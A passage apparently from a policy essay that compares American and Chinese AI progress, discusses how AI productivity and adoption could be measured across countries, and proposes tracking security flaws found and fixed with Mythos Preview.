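| The gap between American and Chinese labs as AI does more of the research | It stays near seven months | It grows steadily |

The productivity comparison requires surveying firms in every country with the same question, preferably how many hours of work involve AI instead of whether anyone uses it. China's planning agency would have to publish what its 80% figure measures. Even then, the comparison would take years, and it would show the value of using models more clearly than the harm from not building them, since France and Singapore can buy American models.

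The test with Mythos could come much sooner, as one forecast has a Chinese model matching Mythos Preview around March 2027. Companies that have had access to Mythos Preview since April 2026 could record now how many serious flaws they have found, how many they have fixed and how many of their customers have installed the fixes.
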